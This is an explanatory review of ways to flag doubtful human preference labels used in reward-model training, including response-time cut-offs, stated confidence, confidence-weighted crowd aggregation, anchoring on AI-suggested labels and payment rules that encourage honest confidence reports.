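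Workers who disagreed about a pair of responses had read them more slowly than workers who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 (p = 0.006). The slow flag relies on a difference in this direction, but this one is tiny. If the test compared about 3,000 pairs of workers, three for each item, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. By this rough calculation, a disagreeing pair of workers would be slower than an agreeing pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

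The reading paths show why total time is a weak sign of a disputed label. Workers who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed with others more often, and de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign of indecision. Workers who reread something agreed with others more often, and most of them finished with the response they then chose, as if to confirm the choice. Both habits add to the total time.

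Workers read only about 55% of the words in the responses, partly because they passed over short, predictable words, and they skipped more of the response they rejected. The skipping seemed harmless, since workers who disagreed had covered as much of the text as those who agreed. A quick label may therefore come from someone who saw early that one response was worse and stopped reading it. Throughout the data set, however, workers uncovered the text with a mouse, which is slower than ordinary reading and may change how people read.

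The relation was about as weak in the ordinary annotation times of MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues compared with agreement among raters.

Extreme times may be more useful than these averages suggest. The raters for *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* scored single AI responses, and in about 8% of cases two raters' scores were more than 2 points apart. In many of these cases, a rater had either worked very quickly and given several responses the same score, or taken more than 1,000 seconds. To use extreme times to flag suspect labels, a company would also need to know how often they occurred when raters agreed.

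### Minimum-time cut-offs

Many projects discard answers that come too quickly, and they choose the limit in different ways. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of ratings of how attractive images and video clips are, set its limits at 10 seconds for an image and 30 for a clip after the researchers did the task themselves. It removed 3,254 faster answers and flagged any rater who fell below the limit more than 20% of the time. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared several methods and chose 5 seconds for every question on its test. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026) plotted response times from a language-learning app, which had an early peak of rapid clicks. It set the limit at the dip after that peak, at 1.04 seconds, and dropped 5,662 multiple-choice answers.

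De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of judgements for which workers had looked at less than a tenth of the words. This is a better test of guessing than response time, because a person who has read nothing cannot have a preference between the responses.

Educational researchers have studied response-time cut-offs most closely, because students often guess on tests that do not affect their grades. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Finnish students' answers to 98 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the 2022 international PISA tests.

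One established method for setting a response-time cut-off for rapid guesses assumes that these guesses are right only as often as chance. It calculates the share of correct answers among all those given up to each moment and sets the cut-off at the last moment when that share crosses the chance level. Another method uses only response times. It fits two overlapping bell curves to their logarithms and sets the cut-off at the dip between the two peaks. Neither method gave a cut-off for about a third of the questions.

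Holopainen and colleagues propose choosing the response-time cut-off with the highest mutual information, which is how much knowing the side of the cut-off an answer falls on reduces uncertainty about whether it is right. In the 1,000-label example, a cut-off that separates exactly the 100 guesses from the other labels gives 0.048 bits. A cut-off that also caught 100 quick, honest answers to easy pairs would give only 0.013 bits, and the share of flagged labels that are wrong would drop from 50% to 28%.

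The table shows the cut-offs for three questions that the researchers picked to illustrate the methods' strengths and weaknesses, so these questions are not typical.

| Median response time | Most information about correctness | Accuracy crosses chance | Dip between two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 s | 5 s | none | 6 s |
| 58 s | 52 s | 66 s | 17 s |
| 40 s | 102 s | 159 s | none |

A cut-off of 102 or 159 seconds on a question with a median response time of 40 seconds would count most students as guessers. These questions were hard, and only about 30% of students answered correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so accuracy hardly distinguished students who tried from those who did not. In simulations, the new method always gave a cut-off, but the cut-off was less reliable when the accuracy of students who were trying was close to chance.

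Preference labels have the same weakness, since guessing is right 50% of the time and judgements of nearly equal responses are right only slightly more often. A company will detect guesses most easily on pairs with an obvious answer.

Holopainen and colleagues also tried their method on the options students picked, without using the correct answers. On some questions, the quickest students avoided the first and last options, and the method found a sensible response-time cut-off from that habit alone. A company could check preference labels in a similar way. If software randomly places responses on the left or right, real preferences should split evenly between the sides, so quick labels that favor one side are a sign of guessing. This check would miss raters who guess by alternating sides.

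### What spoils raw times

Text length can outweigh every other influence on response time. The items in PreferRead, including the prompt, ranged from 52 to 825 words. At 315 milliseconds a word, reading one would take between 16 seconds and more than 4 minutes. By comparison, workers who disagreed and workers who agreed differed by about 6 seconds on two responses of average length.

Size can also make one kind of item seem harder to label when it is not. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) describes 187 people who labelled storm or disaster damage to buildings in aerial images. The median time was 8 seconds for a satellite image tile and 2 seconds for a drone image tile, but the satellite tiles contained more buildings. The median time per building was 1.7 seconds for satellite images and 2.0 for drone images. The software recorded only whole seconds, so it could not have shown small differences.

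Some answers look slow because the rater paused, for example to take a phone call. Researchers often trim the longest times for this reason, and the language app team removed the slowest 5%. Trimming conflicts with the idea that slow answers come from hard pairs, and researchers can't tell from a single recorded time whether the rater paused or struggled.

Raters also differ in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six scales. The median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds across raters. Someone who read both stories in full in 108 seconds would have to read more than 500 words a minute, about twice a normal reading speed, and would have no time left for the ratings. The researchers still kept the data from one very rapid rater, partly because that person's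 pace stayed steady. A steady pace makes a late loss of interest less likely, but someone who skimmed from the start could also keep a steady pace.

People get faster with practice without becoming careless. Beck and colleagues' workers spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on the later ones, but everyone saw the same three tables first, so those tables may have needed more time. In the Setswana project, a fixed limit of 9 seconds would have marked less than half of the labels in the training batch as too fast, but more than half in the sixth batch.

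### Setting the cut-offs

A company that wants to use response times should first log when each pair appears, when the rater chooses and when the browser window is out of view. It should save these times for each pair, not only for the session. If raters also have to score or justify their choice, the software should record the time of the choice separately.

The next step is to adjust for length by fitting a line to the rater's own labels that predicts response time from the number of words, then dividing each time by the predicted time. Suppose a rater typically needs 20 seconds plus 0.2 seconds a word. The line predicts 40 seconds for a pair with 100 words and 120 seconds for a pair with 500. A 40-second answer then scores 1.0 on the short pair and 0.33 on the long one, where the label is worth checking. Dividing by the number of words instead would overcorrect, because part of the time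 does not depend on the text. This rater's normal times would come to 0.40 seconds a word on the short pair and 0.24 on the long one.

Fitting a separate line for each rater also removes differences in speed between people. Recent labels should count more than old ones, so that the prediction adjusts as raters get faster with practice. Sorting labels into groups by rater and length is simpler, but the groups soon become too small. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the MultiPref labels by rater alone, 2% of the labels had no others to be compared with. Adding 32 length groups raised that to 42%. Adjusting for length can remove a little useful information, since raters in MultiPref agreed slightly less about longer texts.

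However, comparing people only with themselves misses a rater who always guesses, because that rater's times are normal by their own standard. The company therefore also needs pairs with known answers, such as a response with a planted factual mistake next to the correct version. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which models how long people take to pick out and rank words, used questions with known answers to remove inattentive workers before analysing any times.

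The company can then sort the known-answer labels by adjusted time, divide them into groups of equal size and plot the accuracy of each group. If guessing is common, accuracy in the quickest group should be close to 50%, and the fast cut-off belongs where accuracy starts to climb. If accuracy is already high in the quickest group, a fast cut-off is unnecessary. A slow cut-off makes sense only if accuracy falls in the slowest groups. Tasks that call for different kinds of thinking need separate plots, because slow answers may be more accurate in some of them.

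Such plots need a lot of data. In the example, the company would need about 340 known-answer labels in each group to tell an error rate of 21% from one of 13% with reasonable confidence. Pairs with known answers are also usually obvious, so they help to find guesses but hide the mistakes that raters make on hard pairs. The set should include some mistakes that are hard to spot, like those that Beck and colleagues' workers missed.

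The safest approach is to choose the cut-offs on half of the known-answer labels and test them on the other half, because cut-offs tuned to one set of labels will look better on that set than on new ones. Labels with response times below the fast cut-off are worth collecting again or deleting. Slow labels are better kept, with extra raters for the most important pairs.

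## Stated confidence as a sign that a preference label is wrong

Response times are hard to interpret because text length, pauses and a rater's usual pace all affect them. A company can instead ask raters how sure they are of each choice. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and an honest rater can report things that response times don't show, such as guessing between two equally poor responses or clicking the wrong one.

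### Calibration and resolution

A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the labels they give at 80% confidence are right. Resolution is how well the confidence ratings separate right labels from wrong ones. A rater who is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has perfect calibration but no resolution. If the same rater instead stated 55% for every right label and 52% for every wrong one, their calibration would be poor but their resolution would be perfect.

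A flag marks the lowest ratings whatever their values, so it works only if the ratings have resolution, meaning they tend to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones. A company can also correct poor calibration afterwards, but the correction can't add resolution. For example, if labels given at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time on pairs with known answers, the company can treat "90%" as 70%.

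One way to measure resolution is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 50% when the ratings are useless and 100% when they are perfect. Suppose a rater's four right labels have ratings of 90, 80, 70 and 60, and the two wrong labels have ratings of 75 and 50. That makes eight pairs of a right label and a wrong one. All four right labels are rated above 50, but only two are rated above 75, so the resolution is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

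The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 labels, 170 of them wrong. It assumes that the company flags the 330 labels with the lowest confidence, and that the ratings of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Resolution | Wrong labels among the 330 flagged | Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 | 17% | 33% |
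| 60% | 75 | 23% | 44% |
| 75% | 107 | 32% | 63% |
| 90% | 145 | 44% | 85% |

In that example, flagging 330 slow answers caught 69 wrong labels, so confidence ratings would do slightly better even with a resolution of only 60%. Suppose raters knew whether each label was a guess, a judgement of a hard pair or a judgement of an easy pair, and stated the true accuracy of that kind of label (50%, 70% or 95%) as their confidence. Their calibration would be perfect, but their resolution would be only 78%. To do better, they would have to notice particular mistakes, which raters do more often if they rate their confidence after choosing.

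### Weighting crowd labels by confidence

Crowdsourcing researchers began using stated confidence to combine several people's answers before anyone trained chatbots on preference labels. Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores*, asked 100 workers to choose between two names for the bird in each of ten photographs and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.455), but many were far too confident or not confident enough.

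Oyama and colleagues therefore extended a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene to estimate how far each worker's confidence ratings can be trusted. The original method alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each worker's accuracy until both stop changing. The extended version also estimates how often each worker is "sure" (gives a rating above their own median) when right and when wrong.

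Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time, and is sure on 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The odds that a sure answer from this worker is right are 0.42 to 0.09, or 4.7 to 1. For an unsure answer, they are 0.28 to 0.21, or 1.3 to 1. One sure answer therefore outweighs two unsure answers against it from similar workers. If another worker with the same accuracy is sure on 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, the odds for a sure answer are 2.5 to 1, barely better than the 2.3 to 1 that accuracy alone gives, so the method gives little weight to that worker's confidence.

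With 5 or 10 workers per photograph, using confidence gave more accurate labels than a majority vote or the original method. With 50 workers, a simple majority did just as well. Similarly, on 120 yes-or-no general knowledge questions, confidence helped with about 5 answers per question but not with 10. Preference data usually have between one and four labels per pair, so confidence could help there. But ten photographs is a small sample, and a method that estimates each worker's habits separately needs many labels from each worker.

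Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, also found a benefit from using confidence ratings. Their workers decided whether a cluttered image contained a given object and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. A machine-learning classifier labelled the images more accurately when it received the workers' average confidence as an extra input. The researchers first removed 45 of the 251 workers as insincere, so the result applies to people who were trying.

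*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* reaches the opposite conclusion through theory and simulation. In its model, honest workers can skip questions, and coarse confidence ratings add nothing once each worker's vote is optimally weighted. But the model assumes that all questions are equally hard and gives each worker a single weight, which depends on how many questions they answered. The result therefore applies to ranking workers, not to finding one worker's weakest answers. Letting people skip questions, as the paper recommends, would also remove some guesses from preference data.

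### Sure of the popular answer

In these experiments, most people were usually right. The psychologist Asher Koriat studied what happens when most people are wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), he had people answer two-choice questions alone and rate their confidence, then paired them for the analysis only. For each question, he used the answer of the more confident member of the pair, after adjusting the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

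| Questions | More accurate member of the pair | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which display contains the odd one out | 67.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

Choosing the more confident person's answer beat the better member of the pair on questions most people got right, and did worse than either member on questions most people got wrong. Koriat's earlier results on general knowledge suggest the same pattern. If two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong. *When Two Heads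 Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) also reports this pattern.

Koriat proposes that people bring to mind a sample of considerations and feel sure when most of them favor the same answer. People draw on much the same considerations, so those who choose the popular answer usually feel surer because more of their considerations agree, whether or not the answer is true.

The diffusion model gives the same result if a misleading question has a negative drift rate. Suppose the boundary is 1 and people rate their confidence 0.7 seconds after choosing, based on the evidence for their answer at that time. At a drift rate of +1, 88% of answers are right and the resolution is also 88%. At a drift rate of −1, both figures are 12%, so errors tend to get higher confidence ratings than right answers. If a fifth of the questions are misleading, they produce about two thirds of all errors, and the overall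 resolution falls to 62%. Response times cannot separate the misleading questions from the others, because decisions take equally long at +1 and −1.

How well stated confidence identifies wrong labels depends on what the company counts as wrong. If a wrong label is one that contradicts the majority, confidence is useful, because Koriat found that people who give the minority answer tend to be less sure. It is also useful if a wrong label is one that the rater would later take back, because people who answered the same question on several occasions were surer when they gave their more frequent answer. But if a fact settles which response is better, neither low confidence nor a majority vote will reveal the mistakes that most people make, such as preferring a fluent response with a plausible false claim.

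Asking the same person twice and keeping the more confident answer helped much less than comparing two people. When Koriat repeated the line and shape tasks a week later, accuracy on the questions that most people got right rose from 81.2% to 82.5%. One person's two answers were correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 for two different people, so the second answer added little new information.

### Confidence ratings in recent labelling projects

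In many recent projects, researchers record a confidence rating with each label. They seldom know which labels are wrong, so they mostly compare confidence with agreement among raters.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, studied a task close to preference labelling in which each pair had an intended answer. Six people compared 150 pairs of records of AI agents serving customers, where the researchers had instructed the agent to perform better in one record than in the other. Three people judged each pair and rated their choice as a guess (0), a leaning (1) or certain (2). The researchers then dropped the 46 pairs on which an AI judge disagreed with the intended answer. The majority choice matched the intended answer on 85% of the remaining pairs, but on only 22 of the 46. Yet dropping the 46 raised people's average confidence by only 0.02, so they had been almost as sure on those pairs.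 Their ratings would therefore have been a poor way to find pairs with a doubtful intended answer. This may not be a fault in the ratings, since people could be rightly sure that an agent had not followed its instructions.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared people's confidence with an AI judge's on the same items. When the AI judge gave its top confidence rating, it agreed with people 97.0% of the time if they also gave their top rating, and 66.7% if their confidence was low. When the AI judge was one step less confident, its agreement with the most confident people was no better than chance. So people's confidence predicted agreement only on items where the AI judge gave its top rating.

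In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people scored how subjective each text was and rated their certainty on a three-point scale. The researchers expected people to be less certain about texts they disagreed on more, but the correlation between certainty and disagreement was only −0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) points out that people can disagree about a subjective question and all feel confident. Agreement in that study was moderate (a kappa of 0.52), yet in at least half of the items all the stated confidence went to the majority label.

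The diffusion model can explain why confidence goes with agreement in some cases and not in others. If raters share a preference and differ only because of noise, they disagree when the evidence is weak, which also makes them unsure. If they have different standards, their drift rates can be large and opposite in sign, so they may disagree quickly and confidently. Low confidence is therefore a better sign of error than of differences in taste, and a company that judges its confidence ratings by how well they predict agreement will underestimate their value where tastes differ.

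### "Much better" and "sure that it is better"

Preference datasets more often record how much better the chosen response is, which is different from how sure the rater is. A rater can be certain that one of two nearly identical responses is slightly better because the other has a typo. A rater can also know that one of two opposite pieces of legal advice must be much worse without knowing which.

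The diffusion model gives separate estimates of preference strength and the chance that a choice is right. Suppose, as in the earlier formula for confidence, that drift rates across pairs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a choice takes t seconds, the best estimate of the drift rate, which is the preference strength, is a/(t + 1), and the chance that the choice is right is Φ(a/√(t + 1)).

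| Rater and decision time | Estimated preference strength | Chance that the choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty (a = 1), 1 second | 0.50 | 76% |
| Cautious (a = 2), 3 seconds | 0.50 | 84% |
| Cautious (a = 2), 7 seconds | 0.25 | 76% |

For one rater with a fixed boundary, preference strength and confidence both fall the longer the rater takes to respond, so ranking that rater's labels by either one would give the same order. Different raters can report the same strength with different confidence, or the reverse.

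Rating scales often mix how much better a response is with how sure the rater is. In 2022, Anthropic had crowd workers choose between two responses on a slider that also showed how strongly they preferred one, but the data it published list only which response won. In 2023, Meta's raters for Llama 2 picked one of four grades, the lowest of which combined "negligibly better" with "unsure". Meta trained the reward model to score the winner higher by a larger margin when the rater had called it much better. If the winner already leads by 2, the gradient pushing the scores apart is 0.12 in ordinary training and 0.27 with a margin of 1. The margin improved the reward model's accuracy slightly, mainly on pairs with a clear winner. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew, and instead trained only on pairs with the top two grades.

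Other datasets derive the strength of a preference from separate ratings of each response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes how raters for HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000 pairs, scored each response from 1 to 5. A gap of 1 counts as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. MultiPref's raters said directly whether the response they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In about 39% of MultiPref pairs, raters chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, so a strong preference doesn't guarantee that other people will agree.

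Dsouza and Kovatchev saw the same thing on a smaller scale. Their students called the preferred response "much better" in 36% of judgements and "a little better" in 44%, and had no preference in the rest. In 13% of pairs, one student called a response much better and the second student preferred the other response. Removing those pairs raised agreement from a weighted kappa of 0.43 to 0.72. A rise was almost certain, because the removed pairs were the ones with the worst disagreement.

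Developers still rarely use strength ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev wrote in January 2025 that most recent reward models were trained only on which response won, and Kaufmann and colleagues described this as standard practice that December. Kaufmann and colleagues add that explicit ratings take raters extra effort and that people may not judge their own preferences well. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of votes, and gives a pair more weight in training when its reliable raters agree. That method needs several raters for each pair, whereas a single rater can give a confidence rating.

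### Labels that an AI suggested first

Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people review labels suggested by an AI model. Their 410 crowd workers read quotes from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccines in New York during the pandemic, and marked which of a list of themes each quote contained. They did not compare responses. Five people labelled each of 200 New York quotes. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's suggestions as text below the quote, and some saw the suggested themes already highlighted. The text suggestions came with or without a note that they were from an AI.

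| New York quotes | Average time per quote |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54 s |
| GPT-4 suggestions in text | 78 s |
| GPT-4 suggestions in text, marked as from an AI | 79 s |
| GPT-4 suggestions already highlighted | 66 s |
| Suggestions in text from another model, Llama 3.1 | 91 s |

The suggestions did not save time. Workers who had them may have spent part of the extra time on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. After the task, all the groups with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers than the group without, by a small to medium amount.

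The answers also moved towards the AI's. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had listed. With suggestions on the screen, they chose 81% to 87%. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and on 38% when the themes were already highlighted. One theme, about basing health decisions on data, rose from 4 quotes to 19. GPT-4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the labels it had influenced.

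The themes have no known correct answers, so the AI's suggestions may have improved some labels. Workers failed simple test questions equally often with and without suggestions, so they had not stopped reading. But the suggestions raised both confidence and agreement, and a company using either to find doubtful labels would have flagged fewer, whether or not the labels had improved. The workers rated their confidence only once, at the end, which means the ratings could not have identified particular labels anyway. A company should collect raters' own choices and confidence before showing them an AI's verdict.

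### Confidence and response time together

Oyama and colleagues suggested comparing confidence with automatic measures such as response time, but left this to later work. The models in the earlier sections give some idea of the likely result.

If a rater's stated confidence were the true chance of being right, given everything the rater had noticed, including how long the decision took, response time would add no information about whether the label was wrong. Among labels given 80% confidence, quick and slow ones would both be right 80% of the time. Response time adds information only if raters do not fully account for it or do not report their confidence honestly.

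Suppose a rater bases confidence only on the evidence and ignores the time. Half the pairs are easy (a drift rate of 2) and half are hard (0.5), the boundary is 1, and 0.7 seconds after the choice the evidence for the chosen response is still 1. A choice that took a quarter of a second is right 82% of the time, while one that took four seconds is right 73% of the time, although the rater gives both the same confidence rating. The real gain from considering response time as well as stated confidence is probably smaller, because people seem to use decision time when they judge their confidence, at least in tasks with moving dots.

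Combining two signs of difficulty also has a limited effect. In the 1,000-label example, 21% of the slow labels were wrong. If raters were also unsure on 70% of the hard pairs and 20% of the easy ones, the same rates at which they are slow, and if confidence were independent of speed within each type of pair, labels that were both slow and unsure would be wrong 26% of the time. Signs of difficulty alone cannot raise this above 30%, the error rate on hard pairs. Low confidence can pick out labels with a higher error rate only when raters notice that a particular choice was a mistake.

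Response time and confidence are most useful together when they disagree with the usual pattern of quick, sure answers and slow, unsure ones.

| Label | Likely causes | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and unsure | A guess that the rater admits, or a slip noticed at once | Ask the rater again |
| Quick and sure | A clear pair, a misleading pair, or a guess that the rater hides | Check a sample against known answers |
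| Slow and unsure | Two responses of nearly equal value | Add raters if the pair matters |
| Slow and sure | A cautious rater, a long text or a pause | Keep the label |

Labels that raters give quickly and with low confidence are the best ones to check. A guess is wrong half the time, and a slip that the rater has noticed is wrong more often. If the confidence scale runs down to "sure I was wrong", the company can tell the two apart, then replace the guesses and reverse the slips. It couldn't tell either from a quick answer to an easy pair by response time alone.

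A rater may also take a long time to choose a label but be sure of it. A company that used response time to decide which labels to check would waste money checking this one, while a company that used the rater's stated confidence would accept it.

Quick, confident mistakes are the dangerous ones. On a misleading pair with a drift rate of −2, a person with a boundary of 1 chooses the wrong response 98% of the time, takes about half a second to decide, and is about 95% sure of that choice 0.7 seconds later. Judged by response time and stated confidence, this label would look like one of the best in the set.

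### Scales, skill and pay

Raters use confidence scales differently. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which covers the mood of online comments during Bangladesh's July Uprising, raters gave confidence scores from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.82, and 87.3% were at least 0.7. The dataset includes them so that users can filter by confidence, but a fixed cut-off of 0.7 might mostly remove the work of modest raters. Koriat solves this by adjusting each rater's scores to a common average and spread, and Oyama and colleagues do so by comparing each score with the worker's own median. Both methods have the same drawback as comparing response times within raters, which is that a person who is rightly unsure of everything ends up looking like everyone else.

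The same person may also use a scale differently from one day to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. These scores measured quality and harm, but a confidence scale relies on the same kind of self-report. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can choose "don't know", a simpler way for raters to admit that they have no preference.

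*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that people who label data usually judge their own confidence well, but that unskilled ones tend to overestimate themselves. Stated confidence is therefore least useful from the raters whose labels most need checking. For example, a rater who cannot spot an error in a proof will not feel unsure about missing it.

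Pay also affects the confidence raters report. If a company deletes unsure labels and pays only for those it keeps, raters will soon learn to say they are sure. Schroeder and colleagues told workers that their self-ratings would not reflect on their performance. This removes the penalty for honesty, but it does not reward workers for taking care.

A payment rule can give raters a reason to state their confidence honestly. If a rater states a confidence of c, as a number between 0 and 1, the company pays 1 − (1 − c)² when the label is right and 1 − c² when it is wrong. A rater with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by stating 0.7, but only 0.70 by claiming to be certain. The points in van den Berg and colleagues' dots task had a similar effect.

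Such a rule needs a known correct answer, so it works only on pairs where the company already has one. Raters should not be able to tell which pairs those are, or they will be honest only on those. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would avoid the need for known answers, but it would reward them for predicting what other people choose, and on a misleading pair the wrong answer would pay the most.
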